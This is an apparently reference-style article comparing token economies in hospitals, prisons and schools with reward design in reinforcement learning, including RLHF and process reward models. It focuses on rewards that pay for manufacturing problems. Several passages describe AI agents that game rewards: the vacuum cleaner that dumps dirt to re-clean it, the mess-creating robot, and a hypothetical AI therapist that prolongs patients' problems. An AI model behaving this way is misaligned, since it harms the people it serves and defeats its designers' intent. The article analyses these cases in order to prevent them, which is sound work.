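# Rewarding improvement rather than good conditions: token economies and reward design in reinforcement learning

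## Token economies, reinforcement learning and what each pays for

A token economy is a programme in which people earn tokens for specified behaviour and exchange them for goods or privileges. Psychologists set up the best-known early examples in American mental hospitals in the 1960s, and prisons, schools and clinics copied them. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers attach to events. Both fields took the idea of reinforcement from research on how animals learn.

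Designers of token economies and reinforcement learning systems have to decide whether to reward a good condition, such as a clean yard, or a change towards it, such as picking up litter. Rewarding change has the advantage that nobody is rewarded just because their yard was already clean. A possible drawback is that people could earn more by dropping litter and then picking it up. Whether people and AI systems predictably do this depends heavily on the exact reward rule, which published descriptions often leave vague.

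### How a token economy runs

Allen and Kupfer, in *Token Reinforcement*, trace tokens to experiments in the 1930s at the Yerkes primate centre, where chimpanzees earned coin-like objects they could exchange for food. The programme that made tokens famous as a treatment was for long-term patients diagnosed with chronic psychosis, on a ward at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Ayllon and Azrin (1965), in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*, described how they built it.

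Ayllon and Azrin started with a list of target behaviours for which a patient could earn tokens. They chose behaviours that a patient needed, or would find useful, for living in the hospital. Allen and Kupfer mention self-care, daily living skills, vocational tasks and attendance at activities. Ayllon and Azrin then chose the back-up rewards that tokens would buy. They looked at what patients did a great deal of when nobody restricted it, and sold them the opportunity to do it. For example, if a patient would happily walk the grounds all afternoon, the hospital could charge tokens for a walk.

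A token lets an attendant reward patients as soon as they finish washing, even though the outing it helps to buy may be days away. Ayllon and Azrin also wrote their criteria in objective, standard terms so that ordinary ward attendants could run the scheme without a psychologist beside them.

To test whether the tokens sustained the behaviour they rewarded, Ayllon and Azrin ran six experiments in which they stopped the rewards and later restored them. The behaviour fell considerably each time the rewards stopped and rose again immediately when they resumed. This is good evidence that the rewards kept the behaviour going, but the habits did not last very well without them. The same design could in principle expose people who cause trouble in order to be rewarded for fixing it, because the trouble should shrink when the rewards stop.

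*Applied Behavior Analysis and the Imprisoned Adult Felon* (Milan, Wood and colleagues, 1974) gives a fuller record of prices. It describes a token economy that ran for 420 days on a cellblock housing an average of 22 men at Draper Correctional Center in Alabama. The tokens were points in a chequebook. Every morning a man could earn 60 points for each of four things: getting up on time, making his bed, keeping the area around it clean, and looking neat. Cleaning jobs around the block paid 60 or 120 points each, and the staff assigned them so that everyone could earn 120 a day. Studying in the evening education programme paid roughly 2 points a minute.

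A man who did all his morning tasks and cleaning jobs had 360 points to spend. An hour in the television room cost 60, a cup of coffee 50, a ham and cheese sandwich 300 and a packet of cigarettes 450. Time elsewhere in the prison cost a point a minute. Milan and colleagues considered balancing wages and prices one of the harder parts of the job, because the right balance shifted with the seasons and with turnover among the men.

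The scheme included fines, which psychologists call response cost. A man who entered the television room without writing a cheque was fined the price of an hour there. One who left the block without punching the time clock paid for all the time since the staff last had evidence of his presence. Overdrafts grew by 10% a day, and men with overdrawn accounts could not shop in the canteen or enter the paid rooms. These fines protected the currency. The scheme did not fine anyone for letting a made bed become untidy, and that use of fines matters a good deal for manufactured problems.

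Individual accounts were also meant to protect each man's points. He could spend only from his own chequebook, so points were harder than poker chips to give to a friend or for others to take.

A token economy works only if staff judge performance consistently. At Draper, a correctional officer did most of the weekday ratings, and Milan and colleagues report that he was sometimes stricter with some men than with others. They therefore sent a second rater round with him on 28 mornings. The two raters agreed on 96% of judgements on average, though on one morning their agreement about personal appearance dropped to 56%. The researchers also compared the ratings he made alone with those project staff made on neighbouring days and found no significant difference.

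### How far the programmes spread

Liberman (2000), in *The Token Economy*, counts 110 programmes across the United States and Western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, many of them for patients with schizophrenia whom drugs had not helped enough. The true number was probably far higher, since in 1978 a commission of the American Psychological Association referred to "thousands" of undocumented token economies in hospitals, prisons and nursing homes. If that is even roughly right, most of what happened in these programmes, including any cheating, never appeared in a journal.

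The hospital programmes then dwindled as the hospitals emptied. Liberman gives several reasons why community services did not take up token economies. Many clinicians had trained in psychodynamic theories and disliked the approach. Staff needed a lot of management to stay consistent, and administrators balked at the cost. There was also a practical obstacle, because patients living in town could get coffee and outings without tokens, whereas a ward controls the supply of both.

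Token economies are now most common in schools and in work with autistic people and people with developmental disabilities. Allen and Kupfer call them near-universal in behaviour analysts' services. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, a review of research from 2017 to 2025, found that token economies were a recurring subject in the 31 experiments it covered, some of which measured how much effort people would make to earn a token. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Token Economy Practices in K-5 Educational Settings* found large effects in both general and special education classrooms in primary schools, based on studies published between 2000 and 2019.

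*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a recent paper linking reinforcement learning to behaviour analysis, reports the same large effects. But it also cites an evaluation that applied the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of education research, and concluded that the single-case studies had too many weaknesses for token economies to count as a best practice.

Current programmes are often small. Kesler, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Using a token economy in a first-grade classroom to increase on-task behavior*, describe a programme that a teaching assistant ran for five pupils. Kim (2025), in *Verification of the Effectiveness of a Token Economy Method*, built tokens into digital training games for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. There is still some interest in using token economies in hospitals, and Birath and Hendrick (2024),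 in *Establishing a Token Economy in a Psychiatric Unit*, offer guidelines for inpatient staff. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* describes a scheme in an Italian prison that gave prisoners a smiley-face sticker for each day without aggression, self-injury or destruction of property.

### Reinforcement learning

Suppose the ward buys a bed-making robot trained by reinforcement learning. The state, s, is the situation at a given moment, such as the robot standing beside an unmade bed. An action, a, is something the robot can do, such as pulling up a sheet. The action leads to a new state, s′, and this step from s to s′ is a transition. Transitions can involve chance, because sheets sometimes slip. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the robot collects more reward over time.

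"Over time" needs a definition, and the discount factor supplies one. This is a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which a reward loses weight for each step it is delayed. If the robot receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, training aims to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 if it comes now, 0.9 a step later, and about 0.35 after ten steps. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the robot gives to later rewards.

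Textbooks write the reward function in several forms. R(s) depends only on the state, so it suits a state reward, which is given for the condition that holds at the time of checking, regardless of who brought it about. R(s, a) depends on the state and the action, so it can reward the act itself. R(s, a, s′) also depends on the state that follows, which makes it the natural form for a transition reward, given for a change from one condition to another.

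What a designer is rewarding depends on which events raise the total reward, not on whether the function is written as R(s), R(s, a) or R(s, a, s′). R(s, a, s′) is the most general form, since a designer can ignore some of its inputs, but it can also be converted to simpler ones. Averaging it over the states that might follow gives an R(s, a) with the same expected total. A designer who adds a memory to the state, so that it records "made now, unmade a minute ago", can even write a reward for change as R(s).

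The patient gets tired, may fear a scolding and might like a tidy bed, all of which can limit cheating. The robot has no such limits unless its designers build them in, through the reward or through restrictions on what it can do. However, the robot does not start out with a way to cheat, and it has to stumble on a trick that earns reward during training before training can strengthen it.

For many tasks nobody can write the reward down as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round this by training a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From a large number of such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. In the usual version they fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A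 to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, normally with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. The state here is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the learned score typically arrives once, when the answer is complete. (Engineers call those pieces of text "tokens" as well, which has nothing to do with the tokens on a ward.)

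A process reward model scores each step of an AI system's reasoning rather than only the answer. If the system solves a mathematics problem in twelve lines, an outcome reward depends only on whether the final number is right, while a process reward model gives twelve scores and can identify the line where an error occurred. To train one, developers either have people label the lines or have the system finish the problem many times from a given line and count how often it succeeds. Depending on the design, the score may reward an act, by marking whether the line is correct, or a state, by estimating the chance of success from that point on. Some designers reward a transition, which is the rise in that chance from one line to the next.

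### One bed under different rules

Back on the ward, suppose a bell wakes the patients at 6 a.m. and an attendant inspects the beds at 8. The hospital wants made beds and has tokens to spend. It could use any of these rules:

- **State:** the patient gets a token if the bed is made at the 8 a.m. inspection.
- **Act:** the patient gets a token for each act of making the bed.
- **Transition:** the patient gets a token whenever the unmade bed becomes made.

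On an ordinary morning, the patient gets up, makes the bed and collects one token, whichever rule is used. The rules give different results only when something unusual happens.

The transition rule also has two versions. A one-sided transition reward rewards improvement but doesn't penalize decline. A two-sided one penalizes decline at the same rate as it rewards improvement, so the patient also loses a token whenever the made bed becomes unmade. The table shows what a patient would earn between the bell and the inspection.

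| What happens between 6 and 8 a.m. | State | Act | One-sided transition | Two-sided transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient leaves the bed unmade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The patient makes it once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An attendant makes it instead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody slept in it, and it stays made | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The patient makes it, then goes through the motions twice more | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
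| The patient makes it, strips it and makes it again | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The patient makes it, then strips it and walks off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Stripping a bed in order to make it again is a manufactured problem, meaning a worsening that a patient or agent causes, or learns to cause, because repairing it is rewarded. It earns an extra token under the one-sided transition rule but nothing extra under the state rule or the two-sided transition rule. Padding means adding useless rewarded steps without making anything worse first, such as going through the motions on a bed that is already made. Padding earns well under the act rule. Stripping and remaking the bed also earns extra under that rule, but it is unnecessary work, since the patient can get the same tokens by re-tucking a sheet that was never loose.

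The state rule has weaknesses too. A patient can collect a token for an attendant's work, or by sleeping in a chair so that the bed stays made. None of these rules stops a patient from stealing tokens from a neighbour's drawer. Theft and lying to the inspector are both gaming, but neither leaves a bed in a worse state than before.

The results in the two-sided column depend on starting the count at the bell. If the hospital applied the rule around the clock, each patient would lose a token every night for getting into bed and earn it back the next morning, leaving them nothing to spend. Charging for decline also penalizes ordinary wear as well as sabotage, so a real ward would have to decide which declines to count.

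A problem counts as manufactured only if it occurs because fixing it earns a payment. A patient who makes the bed at seven and lies down on it again at half past may just be sleepy. To show that the payment is responsible, an observer would need to find that more beds come undone when the hospital pays for remaking them than when it does not. The definition doesn't require intention. A patient or robot that once happened to disturb a bed and got paid for fixing it could pick up the habit without any plan.

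### Sorting real programmes by what they paid for

Many token economies mixed these rules, sometimes within a single morning. At Draper, for example, Milan and colleagues credited a man with making his bed if the sheets and first blanket were tightly tucked in, any second blanket lay folded at the foot, and the pillow was flat and at the head. These criteria describe the bed, so this was a state reward, even though it appears on the price list as an activity. A man who failed inspection could fix the fault before the deadline and still collect all 60 points. The cleaning jobs sound more like acts ("empty trash cans in poolroom"), but the staff defined them in the same objective way and may well have checked the bin rather than watched the man empty it. The education programme gave points when a student passed the test on a unit of material. This is closer to rewarding a change, and the change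 is hard to reverse, since a man cannot easily undo a pass in order to earn it again.

The Italian stickers do not fit any of the three rules neatly. Prisoners earned them for a day without certain acts. Each evening the staff asked the men to report on their own behavior, then praised accurate reports and corrected wrong ones. The natural way to game this scheme is to lie about the day, since starting a fight would only lose the sticker.

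General descriptions of token economies can mislead about what patients were rewarded for. Liberman writes that patients received tokens for "exhibiting improvements in their behavior". Taken literally, this describes a transition reward, but he may only have meant that patients earned tokens for behaving well. Without the criteria, we can't tell whether a patient who was already behaving well would have received tokens.

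The actual criteria for earning tokens are often hard to find. *Token Economy* (2017), a review of 96 articles, divides the procedure into six components, which are the target behaviour, the token, the back-up rewards, and three schedules that set how people earn tokens, when they can exchange them and how many tokens each exchange costs. Only 18 of the articles described all six completely enough for someone else to repeat the procedure. The other 78 may still have described the target behaviour, since a gap in any one component was enough to fail. Even so, a reader sometimes can't tell whether a child earned a star for having a tidy desk or for tidying it.

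The older evidence from the bed rule at Draper cannot show whether rewarding change leads people to create problems in order to fix them. The officer credited each bed once a morning, so a man who pulled his blanket loose to tuck it in again would have gained nothing.

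## When causing a problem pays: the argument and its arithmetic

Sabotage earns an agent more reward only when several conditions hold together, and a textbook example shows most of them. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned against judging a cleaning machine by the amount of dirt it cleans up, because a clever one would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly remove it. In a later edition, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a robot vacuum cleaner that gets its best score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar robot, which might create messes because it earns reward for cleaning them. All of these examples are thought experiments.

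### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The payer rewards an improvement each time it happens.
2. Causing a decline costs the paid party less than the next improvement earns.
3. The paid party is able to cause the decline.
4. The payer cannot tell a problem that the party made from one that it found.
5. The payment can recur.
6. The party foresees that this pays, or learns it by trial and error.

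If all six conditions hold, the party does better by causing problems and fixing them than by only fixing the problems it finds. We should expect some parties to cause problems for this reason, but we can't tell from the argument how many will, because people differ in how much they mind making a mess or getting caught.

### The arithmetic of a round trip

In the hospital bed example, suppose the bed starts unmade and the transition reward is one-sided. Making the bed earns the patient 1 token and takes effort worth c tokens, for a net gain of 1 − c. Stripping it takes effort worth d tokens. With probability p, an attendant notices the stripping and fines the patient f tokens, so the average loss from stripping is pf + d. Making and stripping the bed take one step each, and γ is the discount factor.

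A patient who makes the bed once and stops gains 1 − c. A patient standing beside the made bed can also go round again, by stripping it now and remaking it a step later. That costs pf + d now and brings in 1 − c after one step's delay, so it is worth doing when

pf + d < γ(1 − c)

If one round trip is worth making, so is the next, because the patient ends up beside a made bed again with the same choice. The patient then does best to alternate forever. Each cycle of making and stripping is worth (1 − c) − γ(pf + d). A cycle lasts two steps, so each one counts for γ² times as much as the one before, and the total comes to

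[(1 − c) − γ(pf + d)] / (1 − γ²)

The table gives this total for γ = 0.99, c = 0.1 and d = 0.05, except where a row changes one of them.

| Conditions | Alternate forever | Make the bed once and stop |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 42.7 | 0.9 |
| Fine of 1, and the attendant notices half the time | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Fine of 1, and the attendant always notices | −7.0 | 0.9 |
| No fine, but stripping the bed costs 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
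| No fine, but γ is only 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

These calculations use invented values. They show only what a patient would gain if tokens and effort were all the patient cared about.

With the basic values, the average fine has to exceed 0.841 tokens to make stripping unprofitable. If the fine is 1 token, attendants need to notice about 84% of strippings. If they notice only one in ten, the fine has to be more than 8.4 tokens. Refusing to pay for a suspicious repair works much like a fine of 1 token, so attendants would have to catch about 85% of cases. Impatience does little to prevent stripping, because the reward comes only one step later. In this example, γ would have to fall below about 0.06 before stripping stopped being worthwhile for the patient.

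Comparing sabotage with a single repair usually overstates the benefit of sabotage, since many problems come back by themselves. Suppose that at each step there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody else rumples the made bed. A patient who waits for this and remakes the bed earns 8.9 in total. If the bed comes undone by itself as fast as the patient could strip it, waiting earns 45.2, which is more than sabotage earns because the patient avoids the effort of stripping. The incentive to cause problems is therefore strongest where problems have become rare, and a scheme that has nearly succeeded may be more vulnerable to sabotage than one that has just started.

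### When a premise fails

In the condition pf + d < γ(1 − c), d includes distaste and shame as well as physical effort. It is high for a patient who hates the sight of an unmade bed or would be ashamed to strip one. There is no point in causing a problem when c is close to 1, because even the repair is then hardly worth the trouble.

Some parties cannot cause the decline. The chapter that describes the dumping vacuum cleaner also analyses a simpler one that can only move left, move right and suck. Designers could safely reward this machine for each gram of dirt it collects, because it cannot put any back. Restricting what a robot can do is often feasible, but it is much harder to stop a person from making the room they live in untidy.

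However, a party that can't make a problem worse may still be able to avoid solving it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In one standard treatment, a therapist exposes patients to whatever triggers a compulsion, such as handwashing, and asks them to abstain from it. Suppose developers train the AI therapist on a reward learned from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. The learned reward is likely to credit short abstentions, although these are only a step towards a cure. A cured patient brings in no further reward, so the therapist might score best by repeatedly inducing short abstentions without ever building up to longer ones. The therapist would then be prolonging a problem to keep earning reward, which does not quite meet the definition of manufacturing one, because nobody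 gets worse. This behaviour would disappear if the reward came once, for a lasting cure, or if the provider noticed and corrected it.

How well a payer can distinguish problems that workers caused from problems they found depends partly on what it can compare them with. In 2017 Italian police questioned 15 volunteer firefighters in Sicily, accusing them of starting fires to collect the roughly 10 euros an hour they received for putting them out. According to *Sicily fire crew 'caused fires for cash'* (2017), the crew came under suspicion because it went out more often than others. Oman Observer's *Italy busts volunteers who faked and started fires for cash* (2017) gives the figures as 120 incidents against 40. These are police allegations, and they include reporting fires that did not exist as well as starting real ones. False reports are fraud, but they don't damage the countryside. A high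 count can reveal that something is wrong without showing how many of the fires were real, and the comparison works only if the other crews are honest.

The best-documented case of a payer failing to check comes from carbon trading. Under a United Nations scheme called joint implementation, projects could earn credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and sell those credits to other countries. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) describes four Russian plants that earned credits by destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and SF6. Both gases warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, so "you get thousands of credits for every tonne destroyed", as the researcher Lambert Schneider said in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The credits could be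 worth more than it cost to destroy the gas, which means that c, as used above, was well below 1.

After one plant started claiming credits, its rate of generating waste SF6 rose from a historical 2% to 16.9%. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three of the Russian projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and raised gas production to unprecedented levels. Yeo adds that the fourth plant never applied the safeguards. As the host country, Russia approved the projects and issued the credits itself, and it had little reason to be strict because its emissions targets were already easy to meet.

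This is fairly strong evidence that the plants manufactured the problem, because they generated more waste when they could earn money by destroying it. But the comparison is over time at a handful of factories, so other changes there could account for some of the rise. The plants did burn the extra gas, so the harm to the climate came from the credits, which let buyers emit more in exchange for cuts that had not really happened.

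The last premise, that the party foresees or learns the pattern, is easy to overlook. People can't use a profitable trick they haven't discovered, so showing that sabotage would be profitable doesn't show that it happened. The history of bounties on animals includes a case where officials found sabotage and a much more famous one where they mostly assumed it.

### Rats in Hanoi and cobras in India

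In 1902 French officials in Hanoi feared that rats in the city's new sewers would spread plague. The sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so in April the authorities offered the public a few cents for each rat. The historian Michael Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that they asked for tails rather than whole rats because nobody wanted thousands of dead rats at city hall. Vann has also told the story in an article, a book and an interview with Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*.

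Reported kills rose from a few hundred a day to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, with a peak above 20,000. After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails outside the city, and then villages farming rats for the bounty. They also found a network smuggling rats in from across northern Vietnam.

Breeding rats to hand in their tails manufactures a problem, because it adds rats that would not otherwise have existed. Cutting off a rat's tail and letting the rat go is a fake repair, which the authorities could have prevented by requiring whole carcasses. That requirement would not have stopped the farming, because a farmer could kill the rats and still make a profit. Smuggling earned payment for rats that were never part of Hanoi's problem, without necessarily making that problem worse.

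Vann's evidence shows that the Hanoi bounty led some people to breed rats, but not that farming outweighed the killing of wild rats. The file that started the research held about a hundred forms with daily totals and no explanation. Vann worked out the rest over several years from other archives, memoirs and medical records. Vann doesn't estimate in either interview how many of the tails came from farmed rats. The daily totals can't settle this, because the early rise might just reflect more people catching wild rats as news of the bounty spread.

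The cobra story is more famous but has much less evidence behind it. In the usual version, colonial officials in Delhi offered money for dead cobras, and residents began to farm them, then released the snakes when the officials cancelled the bounty. The columnist who retold the story in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) had seen no evidence that it happened, but accepted Vann's account of the rats.

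Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* is the fullest search for the origin of the story. It starts in Madras, where in 1872 the government began paying two annas for each venomous snake. The monthly count went from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later, and the government halved the payment and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the reward, but doubted it because the scrubland held practically unlimited snakes for anyone who wanted to catch them. As in the earlier arithmetic of waiting, people don't need to create a problem when plenty already exist.

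In 1877 the government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards because that would "put a premium on breeding" snakes. The resolution cited no breeder and no investigation. Officials had inferred from the incentive that people would breed snakes, but later accounts reported the breeding as fact. When the government consulted the Bombay Natural History Society in 1887, its secretary called breeding in confinement "highly improbable" and suggested that the rumour came from people keeping snake eggs they had found until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn a reward.

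Sir Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the India Office who strongly supported bounties, argued in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes would never pay because they take so long to grow. The formula supports his argument. If a problem takes k steps to make, γᵏ replaces γ in the condition for profit. With the values used for the bed and no fine, sabotage stops being profitable at 288 steps, even without counting the cost of feeding the snakes. Rats breed within weeks, so the same calculation is much more favorable to rat farming.

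The Friends of Snakes Society found no prosecutions and no record from the time of a breeding operation. The society rescues snakes and has an interest in defending them, and most of its records come from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, while the popular story is set in Delhi. An undocumented farm could still have existed, but without evidence of one, the story doesn't support the claim that bounties lead people to breed pests.

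### Why a reward for the good condition removes the gain

*Intelligent Agents* suggests giving the vacuum cleaner one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Suppose the hospital likewise gives the patient a token for every step that ends with the bed made. With the earlier values, a patient who makes the bed and leaves it alone earns 0.9 in the first step and a token in every later one, for a total of 99.9. A patient who keeps stripping and remaking it earns 42.7, the same as under the transition reward, because each remaking still earns a token. Leaving the bed alone earned nothing after the first repair under the transition reward, but now it earns more than sabotage.

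This holds for state rewards in general. Suppose the best condition gives a reward of m per step, the most that any condition gives. A person who is already in that condition, and can stay there without effort, receives m in every step, so leaving can never bring a gain. Leaving brings a loss if it lowers the reward in any step or takes any effort.

The result depends on being able to stay in the best state. If keeping a bed tidy takes constant work, a patient may let it go, but this is neglect, and tidying it afterwards earns no bonus. "Best" also means best by the payer's measure, which may leave out things that matter.

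A token per step would be expensive, so the hospital might instead pay a hundredth of a token for each step with a made bed. Making the bed and leaving it is then worth 0.9, the same as when the hospital pays a single token for the repair. Alternating is worth −7.0, the same as under a transition reward with a fine of 1 that is certain to be charged. The values match because of discounting. If a patient gains a token for making the bed and loses it one step later, the loss is discounted by 0.99, which leaves a net gain of a hundredth of a token. The state reward pays the same amount for one step with a made bed.

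Despite these advantages, there is a practical reason to reward change. Russell and Norvig noted in 1995 that judging how clean a floor is takes more trouble than weighing the dirt. Paying for litter by the bag is tempting for the same reason.

### Is the difference only a matter of description?

A reader may object that the two kinds of reward are not really different, because a designer can always include the past in the state. This conversion is a routine student exercise, given in aimacode's *Exercise 17.6*, from the online exercises for Russell and Norvig's book.

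The reward for making the bed is easy to turn into what is formally a reward for a state. The state can record whether the bed is unmade, just made, or made some time ago, and the patient gets a token only for "just made". But the patient can still keep earning tokens by stripping the bed and making it again.

This example is consistent with the result about state rewards because nobody can stay in the state "just made". One step later the bed counts as "made some time ago" and earns no reward, and the only way to return to "just made" is to strip the bed and make it again. The objection is still right that writing the reward as R(s) does not by itself remove the incentive to cause problems.

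Giving the reward function a memory can also make causing a problem unprofitable. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a small memory that changes when specified events occur, so that the same transition can earn different amounts depending on what happened before. Two settings, "not yet paid" and "paid", are enough to reward the patient for making the bed the first time and never again. The memory has a limited number of settings, so it cannot keep an unlimited count, but a one-time reward does not require one.

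The remaining distinction concerns whether the bed is made, which is the condition the hospital cares about, whatever else the designer has put into the state. Suppose two patients both start with a made bed and both have one two steps later, but one has stripped and remade it while the other has left it alone. With no fine and the earlier values, the one-sided transition reward gives the first patient 0.841 after effort and the second patient 0. A reward of one token per step gives them 0.841 and 1.99. Stripping and remaking the bed therefore earns more than leaving it alone under the transition reward and less under the per-step reward, and rewriting the states changes neither result.

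*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) defines a related property for reward functions in general. A reward is finitely conservative if any two paths with the same start, end and number of steps earn the same total. The name comes from physics, where the energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends only on the start and end points. Under a finitely conservative reward, a round trip earns as much as staying put for the same number of steps, so any extra effort makes it the worse choice.

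A reward doesn't have to be conservative to prevent sabotage. Paying a token for each step that the bed is made is not conservative, because a patient who leaves the made bed alone earns more than one who unmakes and remakes it, but this is the behaviour the hospital wants. Being conservative matters most for extra rewards that designers add to guide learning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs to extra rewards that lacked this property.

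## Litter experiments: paying for rubbish collected or for clean ground

In the 1970s American psychologists ran experiments similar to the cleaning-robot example, but with people. They wanted a cheap way to get litter off the ground, and most of them paid people to collect it. One experiment also paid for clean ground, so it comes closest to comparing the two kinds of reward directly.

### Bags of rubbish and clean yards

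Chapman and Risley (1974), in *Anti-Litter Procedures in an Urban High-Density Area*, tried several procedures with children living in a low-income housing project, which had 132 residents aged 4 to 13. They repeatedly counted the pieces of litter in randomly selected yards. Paying children for the volume of rubbish they collected reduced the number of pieces only slightly. Assigning yards to children and paying them to clean those yards reduced litter markedly in all the sampled yards, although new litter kept arriving quickly.

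Burr (1980) reviewed litter research in *An Investigation of Littering Behavior in a Provincial Park* and notes that the experimenters measured more litter when they paid by volume. This was because children had filled their bags with household and commercial rubbish. Paying by volume would therefore have seemed more effective than paying for clean ground to anyone who looked only at the bags.

Moving rubbish from kitchen bins into collection bags was gaming, but it doesn't meet the definition of a manufactured problem. That rubbish never lay in the yards, so they were no worse than before. It is padding, like the smuggling of rats into Hanoi. Burr doesn't report any child dropping litter to pick it up again.

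The children also had little reason to drop litter just to collect it. If nobody checks where the rubbish came from, putting a wrapper straight in the bag earns as much as dropping it on the grass and picking it up, and takes less effort. And litter arrived so fast that an honest child could always find more.

### What else changed between the two rules

The payment rules also differed in several other ways, so the experiment does not by itself show that state rewards work better than transition rewards.

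The experimenters paid the children by volume but measured litter by counting pieces. A cardboard box fills much of a bag and counts as one piece, while fifty sweet wrappers take up little room and count as fifty. Even an honest child who wanted to earn as much as possible would have collected the boxes and left the wrappers, which would barely have changed the count.

Assigning yards also determined where the children worked and who was responsible for each place. Children paid by the bag can stay near the biggest pile of rubbish, which leaves nobody responsible for yards farther away. A child assigned a yard has to clear its awkward corners too, and has a reason to tell friends not to drop litter there.

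Once ground is clean, people may litter it less. Burr describes an experiment by the sociologist Thomas Heberlein, who gave students a printed advertisement as they left a classroom. When the area outside was clean, 3.6% dropped it, compared with 16.3% when the area was already littered. Dur and Vollaard (2015), in *The power of a bad example*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale when cleaners came much less often to a randomly chosen part of a residential area for three months. Some residents began to clean up after themselves, but this was outweighed by an increase in littering, and both responses continued for a while after the experiment ended. The effect isn't universal, since Burr also cites a study of a forest picnic area where people littered less when the ground was already littered. If it did occur in the housing project, though, the yards would have been easier to keep clean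 once a rule had got them clean.

The same children went through several procedures in sequence, so each one may have affected how they responded to the next.

There is some doubt about what the yard payment was for. Burr describes it as paying children "for clean yards", which is a state reward. Chapman and Risley describe it as payment for cleaning the yards, which could mean that a child whose yard had stayed clean overnight earned nothing the next day. If so, that child would have had a reason to scatter some litter before starting work. Where litter accumulated rapidly, yards would seldom have stayed clean overnight, so the results would look much the same under either reading.

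Separating the effect of the payment rule from the effect of who was responsible for each yard would take at least two more arrangements. In one, each child would have an assigned yard but earn money for each bag of rubbish collected there. In the other, all the children would share responsibility for all the yards and earn money when the yards were clean.

A later programme, described in *A Student-Based Anti-Litter Program for Elementary Schools* (Gendrich, 1982), resembles the shared arrangement. Pupils at three schools received daily feedback and diagrams of the areas of the school yard that met a standard of cleanliness, and the reward was a weekly film. Litter fell to the acceptable level in all three schools and stayed there even when extra litter was deliberately introduced. So a reward tied to the condition of the ground can apparently work without giving each child a patch of their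 own. But the feedback and diagrams may account for much of the improvement, and the programme did not compare this reward with payment by the bag.

### Paying for collection elsewhere

Paying by volume had only a small effect in the housing project, but several other schemes that rewarded people for collecting litter or putting it in a bin did make their areas cleaner.

The earliest of the litter experiments that Burr reviews took place at Saturday children's matinees in two cinemas. Burgess, Clark and Hendee, who published the experiment in 1971, first recorded how much litter was disposed of properly. They then tried different anti-litter measures on different Saturdays. The results in the first cinema were as follows.

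| What the children received | Share of litter disposed of properly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| A litter bag | 31% |
| A litter bag and instructions to use it | 57% |
| A litter bag and 10 cents for returning it used | 94% |

In the second cinema, a free ticket for each used bag raised the share from 16% to 95%. An anti-litter film and extra bins had very little effect.

These are large effects, but a percentage is a poor way to detect whether children made extra litter to collect. Suppose an audience normally produces 100 pieces of litter and puts 19 in the bin. If the children tear up their popcorn boxes to make 100 more pieces and bag them all, the share collected rises to 119 out of 200, or about 60%, but the amount left on the floor doesn't change. This can't explain a figure of 94% unless the children made an enormous amount of extra litter, and a child paid per bag would gain nothing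 from making more once the bag had something in it. Still, counting the litter left on the floor is a safer measure.

In an experiment published in 1972, Clark, Burgess and Hendee planted litter at a forest campground on two successive weekends and counted how much remained each day. On the first weekend they offered no reward, and the planted litter fell from 160 pieces on Thursday to 56 on Monday. On the second, a researcher in a Forest Service uniform asked 26 children to help clean up and offered each a choice of small rewards, such as a comic book, a badge or a box of gum. The planted litter fell from 145 pieces on Friday to 24 on Saturday.

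Planting litter helps to separate real cleaning from gaming, because the researchers know those pieces were on the ground beforehand. A child can't lower the count of planted pieces by bringing rubbish from home. The researchers also counted the litter that campers dropped themselves, which sabotage would increase. It rose over both weekends, apart from a brief drop after the children's clean-up. One of those weekends had no rewards, so the increase is no evidence that the rewards caused it, but two weekends are too few to rule out a small effect.

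Other schemes rewarded collection in more open settings:

- Kohlenberg and Phillips (1973), in *Reinforcement and Rate of Litter Depositing*, gave some zoo visitors a free soft drink for putting litter in a particular bin. They alternated two-week periods with and without the reward. Visitors deposited most when the drinks were on offer, and the zoo looked better.
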